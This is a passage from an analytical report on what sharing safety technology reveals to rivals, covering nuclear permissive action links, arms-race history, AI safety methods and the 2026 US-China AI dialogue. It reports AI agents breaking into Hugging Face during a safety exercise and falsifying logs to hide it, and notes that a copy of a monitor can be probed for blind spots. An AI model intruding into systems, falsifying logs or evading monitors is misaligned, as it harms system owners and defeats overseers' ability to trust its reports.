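The device at issue in 1962 was the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that NSCAI later used as its model for sharing safety features. The United States was then still fitting PALs to its own weapons. A White House file, the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962), documents a crash programme to install them on nuclear weapons in Europe. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent Kennedy the options in May, and the programme followed in June.

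That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described American safeguards against unauthorized use in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that he meant Soviet officials to notice. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues in Chicago and through Pugwash, a network of scientists that meets informally across political divides.

A speech could be enough because an early PAL was little more than a combination lock on an electrical circuit. The weapon could not be armed until someone entered the right code. The lock was separate from the parts that produce the explosion, so McNaughton could explain its purpose without revealing how an American warhead worked. A Soviet engineer could build a similar lock from ordinary parts, but he would not know how the American one was wired, which he would need to know to bypass it.

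So the Americans shared the idea of the lock but kept its design secret. This also revealed that they had such a lock and were using it. They welcomed this signal of their capability because they wanted the Soviet Union to believe that no American officer could start a war by himself. Disclosing the lock also revealed nothing about which side had better missiles or bigger warheads.

The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons. It is hard to tell how much the American hints contributed, because the Soviets had their own reasons to fear a disobedient officer and might have added the locks anyway.

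### China asks for the same thing

By the 1990s, American engineers had built newer PALs deep into the weapon, so that anyone who tampered with one would probably disable the warhead. These locks were much harder to describe safely than earlier ones, because explaining how they worked meant explaining part of the weapon around them. According to Ding, China repeatedly asked for help, and American officials held back because they feared revealing too much about their own weapons.

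*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) can help check this account. In this memoir, Siegfried Hecker, who from 1986 to 1997 directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, describes his decades of contact with China's nuclear weapons scientists. He isn't a neutral witness, because he argued for cooperation at the time and still thinks it was right, but he quotes from trip reports and policy papers he kept from the 1990s.

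Hecker confirms that China asked, and he dates the first request to well before 1990. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos until 1979, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked him for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

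The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear states from giving anyone a nuclear weapon and from helping states without nuclear weapons make them. A lock is not a weapon, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear state under the treaty. The officials may have had other reasons for refusing, but the one Agnew reported did not concern American secrets or an American lead.

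In May 1994, Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy explaining why China might need help. They had concluded that China designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the high explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. Hecker and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

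Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory that October and came home with a plan to start with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and to include the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department instead limited the work to non-proliferation and to protecting and tracking nuclear material. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. These are mostly fears of know-how transfer, including that China would pass on what it learned.

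Under the restricted programme, the two sides held workshops in 1996, began joint projects in 1997, and demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material in Beijing in June 1998. But Hecker complains that the laboratories lost their close ties with China's weapons designers because the civilian institutes took over much of the work. This fits Ding's theory well, because the scientists who might have shared complex safety technology never had the chance to build the cooperation it required.

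### How the exchange with China ended

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated this and other losses of technology. Its report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. Brandt and Hecker say in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023) that the committee also accused China of using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence. China then broke off contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories.

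A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the head of the CIA. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The information had probably sped up China's work on future weapons by letting it "focus down critical paths". The panel still thought contact between the laboratories could be valuable, including for safety, and asked for a separate study of the benefits and risks.

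The remark about critical paths makes it harder to separate know-how transfer from a capability signal. A designer who learns that the Americans have a small, powerful warhead of a certain shape knows that the shape works and can stop spending time on alternatives. He has learned something about American progress that helps him catch up, even without the blueprints. But in this case the information came from spies, and nobody has shown that China got it from the safety exchange.

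Hecker thinks China learned a great deal from contact with American scientists, but not mainly about weapons. In his view, Chinese visitors wanted to know how the United States built and ran laboratories that attracted good people, knowledge that would stay useful long after any particular secret was out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along apparently similar lines, with large investments in basic science and its own graduate school. If he is right, this was a large transfer of know-how, and keeping PALs off the agenda did little to prevent it.

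The safety improvements that China wanted were also hard to separate from better weapons. During the 1994 visit, Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer before a test ban. Hecker learned only later, from a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that the laboratory had conducted a test that same week to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. According to Zhang, China demonstrated a device with insensitive high explosives in its last test, in July 1996, and the final series led to lighter, smaller and safer warheads. Americans could not easily have helped with the explosives without also helping China build better weapons.

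Later attempts to revive the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of the weapons programme wanted a senior American official to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement on "legal", but others in the Bush administration would not accept "beneficial".

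When Brandt and Hecker worked with Chinese experts again from 2014, they avoided most worries about technology transfer by analysing threats, such as a terrorist with radioactive material, and what a security system should be able to do about them. They assumed China could by then build the equipment it needed. Even this kind of contact now happens mostly outside government. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, held talks between Chinese and American experts near Beijing in July 2026. It says rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security.

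### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. As with China, the locks they could have offered were complex, and the two countries' weapons scientists had little history of working together. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including with helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had decided not to share PALs because of legal restrictions. The treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because it counts Pakistan as a state without nuclear weapons.

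According to the same report, Pakistan suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable Pakistan's weapons. Pakistan was also reluctant to let Americans see where and how it used the other equipment.

The exchange with Russia went much further. From 1994 to 2007, an agreement on warhead safety and security let the two countries' weapons laboratories share unclassified technical information. The technology was at least as complex as anything China had asked for. But American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, starting with work on basic physics that Hecker recalls opened the way to more sensitive subjects. Scientists on both sides had also spent their careers keeping secrets and knew what they could not discuss.

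Russia's economic collapse also made the need obvious. The United States feared that unpaid guards and scientists might sell nuclear material, and Russia needed the money. China's laboratories weren't in similar trouble, so complexity and cooperation don't fully explain why the two cases differed.

### Why the size of the lead hardly came up

In these four cases, American officials worried about exposing their weapons and transferring know-how. They showed little sign of worrying about revealing how far ahead they were, probably because their rivals already knew.

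By the time nuclear testing stopped in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Other countries can detect most underground tests with seismographs, so China could tell it was behind without an offer of safety technology. Russia was close to level, but decades of spying, arms control talks and inspections had given each side a fair idea of what the other had.

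A lock is also poor evidence of how powerful a weapon is. A country could put the same early PAL on a crude bomb or an advanced one. Givers with crude bombs and givers with advanced ones are about equally likely to have the lock, so by Bayes' rule, learning that a giver has one barely changes the estimate of its progress. The scripted missions in the drone test would be much better evidence.

The nuclear cases are weak evidence that the signal is harmless. The United States was the giver in all four, and every recipient had already tested a bomb. The basic technology was also old by the 1990s, and a rival's safer warhead would not have been a sign that a race was nearly over. In two of the four cases the United States refused to share the locks, so we can learn a good deal from those cases about what a giver fears but very little about how a recipient would react.

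No one has shown that an offer of safety technology led the recipient to speed up its weapons programme in any of the four cases. China modernized its warheads in the 1990s, but it was hurrying to finish before the test ban, and the exchange had barely begun.

### What the recipient gives away

Recipients can also reveal things, even before they receive anything, because asking for help with a safety problem means admitting to it. When Agnew's hosts asked him for PALs, their request suggested that China either had none or wasn't satisfied with those it had. Hecker's colleagues used that request, along with later conversations, in their 1994 assessment of what Chinese weapons lacked.

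Agnew's hosts also let him take home drilling cores from Lop Nur, which he had picked up because Los Alamos wanted to know what kind of ground was there. The strength of the tremor from an underground test depends partly on the surrounding rock, so the cores could help American scientists estimate the size of Chinese explosions from far away.

China was open in other ways. In 1990 it showed five American visitors its test site and several weapons laboratories, although it knew that only two of the visitors were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked on intelligence about foreign weapons. Hecker considers that access extraordinary, and he thinks the United States lost one of its few ways of learning about the Chinese programme when the exchange ended. A giver may therefore learn more about its rival than it reveals about itself. This may be a reason for the giver to offer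 help, and for a cautious recipient to turn it down.

China's later objections were about reputation. Many Chinese people believed the Cox report's claim that their scientists had depended on stolen American designs. Chinese colleagues told Hecker that the programme's founders were now held in near contempt, and that even some of the founders' friends and relatives believed the story. They wanted the Americans to put in writing that both sides had benefited. A recipient of AI safety methods might also worry about appearing to need a rival's help, particularly if the offer became public.

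Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch was more practical. A giver could control a finished device it supplied or learn from it, but a recipient that hears only the idea can build its own. The early PAL was therefore easier for the giver to share and for the recipient to accept.

### When news about a rival changed the pace

The offers show little about how recipients react, so it helps to look at cases where states learned about a rival's progress in other ways. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several such cases to illustrate their race model, though some of their history needs correcting.

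The missile gap is the most useful example. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had about 40 such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

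Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the build-up might not have happened if both sides' capabilities had been public. That may be true of its early years, but by their own figures the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead by ten to one, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force, and plans already under way, probably explain much of this. It still differs from the race models, in which a leader that finds it has a wide lead can be more careful.

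They also write that Soviet leaders moved slowly because they knew they were ahead. The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, but the missile was expensive and took many hours to prepare for launch, so the Soviets deployed very few while they worked on better ones. Khrushchev boasted because he knew how weak his missile force was.

The next episode is closer to the case of a giver that reveals its lead. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The Kennedy administration wanted Khrushchev to know that his bluff had failed. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how far he was trying to make up for the imbalance and how far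 he was trying to protect Cuba from invasion. If the imbalance mattered, a rival that had just been told it was far behind reacted by taking a great risk. This is a single disputed case, and Gilpatric offered a warning instead of help, but it is another reason to doubt that a recipient far behind will simply relax.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as the opposite case, in which public news revealed a close race. The Soviet launch in October 1957 surprised Americans, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. That December, a Vanguard rocket lost thrust and exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. A separate Army project launched the first successful American satellite in January 1958.

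The launch of Sputnik should not have been a complete surprise to the American government, because both countries had announced plans for a satellite and American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might launch one in 1957. Much of the pressure to respond came from newspapers and Congress, so the public display seems to have mattered at least as much as the information. A state that quietly offers a rival a safety test might therefore provoke a milder reaction than one that announces the offer at a press conference.

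South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. They wrongly describe its bombs as thermonuclear. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their power from fusion, whereas South Africa built six simple fission bombs that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. Its programme was also less secret than they suggest. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both superpowers pressed South Africa not to use it. The neighbouring states it was most hostile to had no nuclear weapons programmes to speed up. The absence of a race is therefore poor evidence that secrecy prevented one.

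The first atomic bomb is better evidence that ignorance can drive a race. The United States started its project partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else continued. As with the missile gap, news of a large lead didn't stop a programme that fear of being behind had helped to start.

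The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that project's existence from a lack of published research. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found nothing about their discovery and almost nothing new about fission. The leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because the United States was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

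American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back important fission papers, contrary to Emery-Xu and colleagues' statement that American scientists were among those publishing such results as late as 1942. Flyorov noticed that the papers were missing, and he could interpret their absence because he knew the field well enough to tell which ones should have appeared. An outsider reading the same journals might have thought that physicists had lost interest or gone to war.

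Stalin's government ordered work on uranium to resume that September. Flyorov's letter was probably not the main reason, since Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. But his inference was right, and he had drawn it from the Americans' efforts to keep their work secret.

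## What AI safety methods and safety reports disclose about their authors

A rival that receives an AI safety method has much more to go on than Flyorov, who had only some missing papers. It has material such as tasks, code, warning thresholds and perhaps the results of earlier tests. How much it can learn about the giver's progress depends on the kind of method and on whether the giver also shares its findings from using the method.

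### Four risks in four areas of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues assess the four risks of cooperating with a rival for each of four areas of AI safety. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarises their judgements.

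| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes sensitive information | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though formal proofs may uncover unknown properties | Avoidable if partners check only what both already know | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a partner fake compliance |
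| Protocols | Unlikely if they codify existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable on less sensitive topics | No direct harm, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps only slightly | Possible, but hard to hide from the other partners | Possible if it builds on national infrastructure | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except by giving developers a target | A concern with elicitation techniques and tests of dangerous abilities | Likely for cyberattacks, unlikely for biased content | Limited for shared datasets, greater for joint tests of real models |

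Bucknall and colleagues find verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation because partners can keep both close to what they already know. A protocol mostly records existing practice. A verification method confirms or refutes a claim already made, and partners can choose claims that reveal little. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. It doesn't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, though these bring a rival closer to working tools and real models.

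The risk of exposing sensitive information covers secrets such as a data centre's security systems, as well as signals of the giver's capability. The four areas look rather different to a giver that cares mainly about those signals.

### The same areas, judged by what they signal

Sharing a verification method reveals little about the giver's capability, but using it on the giver's own systems can reveal a lot. A tool that measures the computing power used in a training run would look much the same whoever built it. If the giver lets the recipient use the tool in the giver's data centres, the recipient gets a verified figure for one of the main ingredients of capability. Proving some figures can also put pressure on the giver to disclose others, because the recipient may assume that any figures withheld are unfavourable.

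A protocol that codifies textbook practice is a very weak signal of its proposer's capability, since a state at any level could have proposed it. A protocol that sets capability thresholds is a stronger signal. RAND includes red lines and "if-then commitments" among the less technical subjects it considers safer to discuss with China. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises a specific safeguard if its system reaches a specific ability. Suppose a state proposes special safeguards for drones that can choose a new target after losing contact with their commander. The state may only be planning ahead, but the recipient will wonder why it picked that ability.

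Bucknall and colleagues expect partners who share infrastructure to detect each other's progress more easily, so a rival is less likely to gain a large advantage unnoticed. They offer this as a reassurance, but it is a drawback for a giver that wants to hide its lead. General software for running tests reveals far less. Inspect, which the UK's AI Safety Institute built, works with whatever tasks its users supply, so another country can adopt it without seeing anybody's secret tasks or results.

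Evaluations are probably the most revealing of the four areas, because the people who write them usually have particular systems in mind.

### What engineers can infer from each kind of method

A useful test contains tasks that the system sometimes fails. In a standard statistical model of test scores, a pass-or-fail task gives p(1 − p) units of information about a system's ability, where p is the system's chance of passing. This value is 0.25 for a task the system passes half the time and about 0.05 for one it passes 95% of the time. Designers who want to measure a system efficiently therefore write many tasks near its limits, and a rival that sees the tasks can guess where those limits are.

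Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 missions in the drone package use between 150 and 250 drones, and only a handful use more than 300. The giver's swarm probably works some of the time with about 200 drones. If the recipient runs the same missions and finds that its own swarm breaks down above 80, it can roughly estimate the gap between the two swarms without seeing any of the giver's results.

The estimate could be badly wrong. The designers may have written missions for a swarm they expect in three years, or the package may be three years old. They may also have included situations they fear but have never seen. A safety test is harder to interpret in this respect than a performance test, because part of its purpose is to prepare for things that haven't happened.

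Elicitation techniques draw out a model's best performance, which testers need to know when they are assessing a dangerous ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and is now in some reasoning models' standing instructions. A recipient could use such a technique on its own models the same day, so sharing it mainly gives away know-how.

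The recipient can also use the technique to learn more about a model it already has access to. Suppose the giver sells access to a model, and the recipient's analysts find that it solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks on its own and 65% with the giver's technique. They now know that the model is stronger than they thought, and that the giver probably knew this already. They would learn less about a secret drone, because they would have no drone to try the technique on.

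A recipe for safety training includes examples of good and bad behaviour, and the bad examples give information about a system's abilities because its mistakes depend on them. If the training penalizes a drone for concealing another drone's violation, the giver presumably has, or expects, drones that can recognize a violation and conceal it. The amount of computing power the recipe needs is a clue to the size of the system. Some recipes also improve performance, which Bucknall and colleagues call a capability externality, so sharing one may narrow the capability gap between giver and rival as well as reveal it.

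Monitoring tools watch a system while it works and raise an alarm when it misbehaves. A monitor that compares a drone's position with a map reveals little about the giver, since almost any competent developer could have built it, but one that must raise an alarm within a twentieth of a second shows how fast the giver's system acts. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could cooperate on evaluating monitoring systems without the same risks as evaluating models directly. That seems right about the risk of revealing know-how, but a rival with a copy of a monitor could also practise against it to find what it misses.

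Formal proofs are usually a weak signal of the giver's capability because they cover so little. Bucknall and colleagues describe current methods as severely underdeveloped for language models and for complex agents that deal with people. A giver could realistically prove that the small program that keeps a drone inside a boundary never commands it to leave. The proof would reveal how that program works, and might reveal the drone's top speed if that is one of its assumptions, but it would reveal almost nothing about how well the drone recognizes a target. A proof that covered the whole drone would be a very strong signal, since it would show that the giver had solved a problem most researchers consider far from solved.

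### Accidents as demonstrations

RAND prefers incident reporting to technical cooperation. It notes that China had more practical experience with incident reporting than the United States, since all three of China's AI regulations at the start of 2025 required it in some form. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should report it to whom. Such agreements don't reveal much, but the reports themselves can, as an accident at an American company shows.

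VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

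A safety engineer sees this incident as a failure of containment. A rival's analyst can also conclude that agents built with these models can work in large numbers, break into a real organization's computers and try to cover their tracks. The details that other developers most need to prevent a repeat, such as how the agents got in and which alarms they avoided, are also the best evidence of how capable the agents were.

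An accident can also make its owner look weaker. If the giver reported that its drone swarm had attacked a lighthouse because it mistook the lamp for a missile launch, the recipient might conclude that the giver's drones are worse than it had feared. It would then believe the capability gap is smaller, which in the race models is often more dangerous than believing it is larger.

### Test data, operating limits and weak points

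Sharing a military system's test data, operating limits or list of known failures can show an enemy how to defeat it. This risk is separate from giving away know-how or signalling capability.

Test data reveal much more than the test that produced them. If the giver's drones completed 3,000 independent missions without a violation, the recipient could be 95% confident that their violation rate in such conditions was below about 0.1%. A recipient whose own drones commit a violation once in a hundred missions would know that its rate was at least ten times higher.

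Suppose instead that the file shows 30 violations, 27 of them in missions where an order to break off arrived less than two seconds before the drone fired. The giver's engineers would know what to fix, and the recipient's would know what to check in their own drones. The recipient's electronic warfare officers would also know that delaying the giver's orders by jamming them might give them an advantage. The giver would remain vulnerable until it fixed the fault, which may take years across a whole fleet.

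Operating limits are the conditions within which a safety claim holds, such as the strongest wind, the heaviest jamming and the largest number of drones. A recipient can't use a safety method properly without knowing its limits. But if the giver states that its test results hold for up to 200 drones flying for up to six hours, it reveals roughly what a specification sheet would.

A list of known failures is harder to interpret. A long list could mean that the drone is poor or that a careful team has flown it thousands of times. A new programme has a short list because it has done little flying. The recipient can learn more from the type of failure. A programme whose drones crash into each other on take-off is at an earlier stage than one whose drones fail to agree on a leader.

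Some useful safety material needs no test data. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. Two rivals could write such scenarios about an imaginary drone, which would reveal some of each side's worries but much less than a record of a real drone's failures would.

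### Do safety scores track capability?

Developers often report a model's safety as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single capabilities score, calculated from their results on tests of general ability. On about half of the safety benchmarks, models' scores correlated closely with their general capability and the computing power used to train them.

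Scores for alignment, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that may outperform them) were highly correlated with capability. Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to a model's defences, and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had relatively low correlations. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had a significant negative correlation, as did the risk that a model could help make weapons.

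The paper warned that developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. A rival could use the same correlations to estimate capability from a safety score. If the two have a correlation of r and both follow a bell curve, knowing the safety score reduces the typical error in an estimate of capability to √(1 − r²) of its former size. The error shrinks by 40% if r is 0.8, but by only about 5% if r is 0.3. A score with a correlation of −0.8 is just as informative as one with a correlation of 0.8.

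This probably exaggerates what a close rival would learn, because a correlation across models that range from very weak to very strong is less informative when comparing two models near the top. Suppose r is 0.8 across all models, but the analysts already know that the giver's model lies within a quarter of the full range. The correlation within that narrower range is only about 0.32, and the score again reduces the error by about 5%. A safety score is therefore good evidence that a model is among the leaders, but it is poor evidence of where it ranks within that group.

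The correlations describe only models that existed by mid-2024, and a test of 700 cooperating agents or a drone swarm measures quite different behaviour. But part of the reason for the correlations should still apply, because a system can't reliably obey complicated orders unless it understands them. A giver reveals its capability this way only if it shares its scores. If it sends the benchmark alone, the recipient has to infer that capability from the difficulty of the tasks.

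### When a safety report announces a capability

AI companies already publish a good deal about safety that their rivals can read. Bucknall and colleagues describe how leading developers began to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will identify and manage the dangers of its models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 13 more developers agreed to publish their own by the next summit, in France. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds at which a model's risks would become unacceptable, and plans for what to do if a model crosses one. Several leading Chinese developers signed a separate set of safety commitments.

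When a company announces that a model has reached a danger threshold it has published, it also reveals something about the model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that the cyber abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra had reached such a threshold. In explaining why the model needed stronger protection, OpenAI also told every government and competitor that it believed the model had very advanced cyberattack abilities.

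Declaring a danger threshold reached as a precaution makes a model safer, but it gives rivals weaker evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that a model has the ability, and that the company would declare the threshold reached 90% of the time if the model had it. If the company would make the same declaration only 10% of the time when the model lacked the ability, the declaration raises the analysts' estimate to 90%. If a more cautious company would make it 60% of the time when the model lacked the ability, the estimate rises only to 60%.

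A report that a model has not reached a threshold also reveals a limit on the model's abilities, if the company tested it well and reported honestly.

Published reports offer little evidence of how rivals react, because the documented reactions concern other things. The US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents in the same month as OpenAI's declaration, but the announcements describe risks and benefits in general, and nothing in their wording ties the channel to Astra. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. His suggestion fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than a threshold in a safety framework.

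Bessent has also said that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a clear example of a government treating a rival's capability as a reason to hurry. But he was referring to models being used in cyberattacks, which he could know about without a safety report.

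Chinese laboratories may well have worked harder after reading about Astra, or taken more care with their own models, but either is conjecture. The effect would be hard to isolate because companies tend to publish safety reports at about the time they launch a model, so a rival that speeds up may be responding to the product rather than the report. A cleaner test would need a safety report on a system that nobody outside the company could use. The company's position would then also be closer to that of a state with a secret drone.

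### Do rivals already know the gap?

A giver could argue that sharing safety methods tells its rival very little that the rival doesn't already know. Companies release models publicly and publicize their benchmark scores. Anyone can buy access to many of the best models and test them, and spies may supply the rest. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the models without permission. An analyst can estimate how far behind an open Chinese model is by looking up when an American model first reached similar scores and counting the months between the two.

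The argument is strong for commercial AI. If the recipient already has a good estimate, a vague clue from a test package shouldn't move it much. Suppose the recipient thinks it is eight months behind, with a typical error of two months, and a gift taken by itself suggests four months, with a typical error of four. If all these errors follow a bell curve, the weight the recipient should give to the gift is

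2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2,

so its estimate falls from eight months to 7.2.

If the systems are secret and the recipient's first estimate has a typical error of eight months, the weight is 8² / (8² + 4²), or 0.8, and the same gift lowers the estimate from eight months to 4.8. A recipient that thought it had nearly lost the race might then think it could catch up.

Public statements leave much room for such a change. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Both judgements can be right, since a country can be years behind in chips and much closer in models. But they agree much more on who is ahead than on how far, and the size of the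 gap is what matters most in the race models.

Trump says openly that the United States is the world leader in superintelligence, according to VOA. A state that was behind could say the same, so rivals have little reason to change their estimates of US capability. A lagging state would find it harder to fake a demanding test package, because the recipient's engineers could run it and see whether the tasks made sense.

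Secret military systems lack most of the public evidence available for commercial models. Customers can't test them, companies don't publish their scores, and a parade shows what a drone looks like but not how it selects targets. Estimates for commercial models still help, because military and commercial systems may share engineers, chips and models. But much of a drone's performance depends on its sensors, its resistance to jamming, and how often its crews have practised with it. Commercial benchmarks don't measure these, so a state could be ahead in language models but behind in drone swarms.

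Spies could fill some of these gaps, and a recipient with an agent inside the giver's drone programme might learn nothing new from the safety methods it is given. The giver usually can't tell whether such an agent exists, so it has to judge how much the methods reveal without knowing what the recipient already knew. If the giver is confident that the recipient already knows about its systems, it is most likely to be wrong about the ones it has hidden best.

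### What the United States and China now exchange

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not announced that either will give the other a safety method. Bucknall and colleagues recount an earlier government dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

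The present talks grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng also discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026. Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, but called the technology AI.

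On 10 November, Bessent said the best practices he expects the two sides to exchange also cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials only describe their procedures, they are cooperating on protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider a good area for cooperation between rivals. If they hand over the tests themselves, they are cooperating on evaluations, and each side could start to infer what the other's best models can do.

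Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

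A promise that a person will approve strikes reveals almost nothing about a state's capability, because a state with superb autonomous drones and a state with none can both make it. But inspectors checking the promise would want to see where in the chain from sensor to weapon a person approves the strike, and how long that person has to decide. Those details would show a good deal about how fast the system works.

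The two sides then set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan. One subject they have to settle is the incident channel. When they announced it, they had not said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need a common threshold for sharing those reports with each other, and probably technical staff to do it.

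How much the channel reveals will depend largely on which incidents it covers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The country that was hit would already know what the system did to it, so the warning would mainly add that it was an accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. A warning about one of those might concern a model that nobody outside the laboratory knew existed. It could give the other side more time to prepare, but it would also reveal for the first time that such a model was possible. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

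## How a disclosure can be designed to reveal less

A giver sharing a safety method must choose when to send it, who else will get it and how much detail to include. Each choice affects what the recipient can infer. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) examine these choices for track II dialogues, unofficial meetings between private citizens such as academics. They want the meetings to avoid "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which information about a country's offensive or dual-use AI capabilities gets out against its government's wishes.

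Guest and Williams think a disclosure that reveals the giver's capability could help a rival plan around a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces. They consider these dangers a firmer reason for caution than any effect on racing, since formal race models give conflicting results about that effect.

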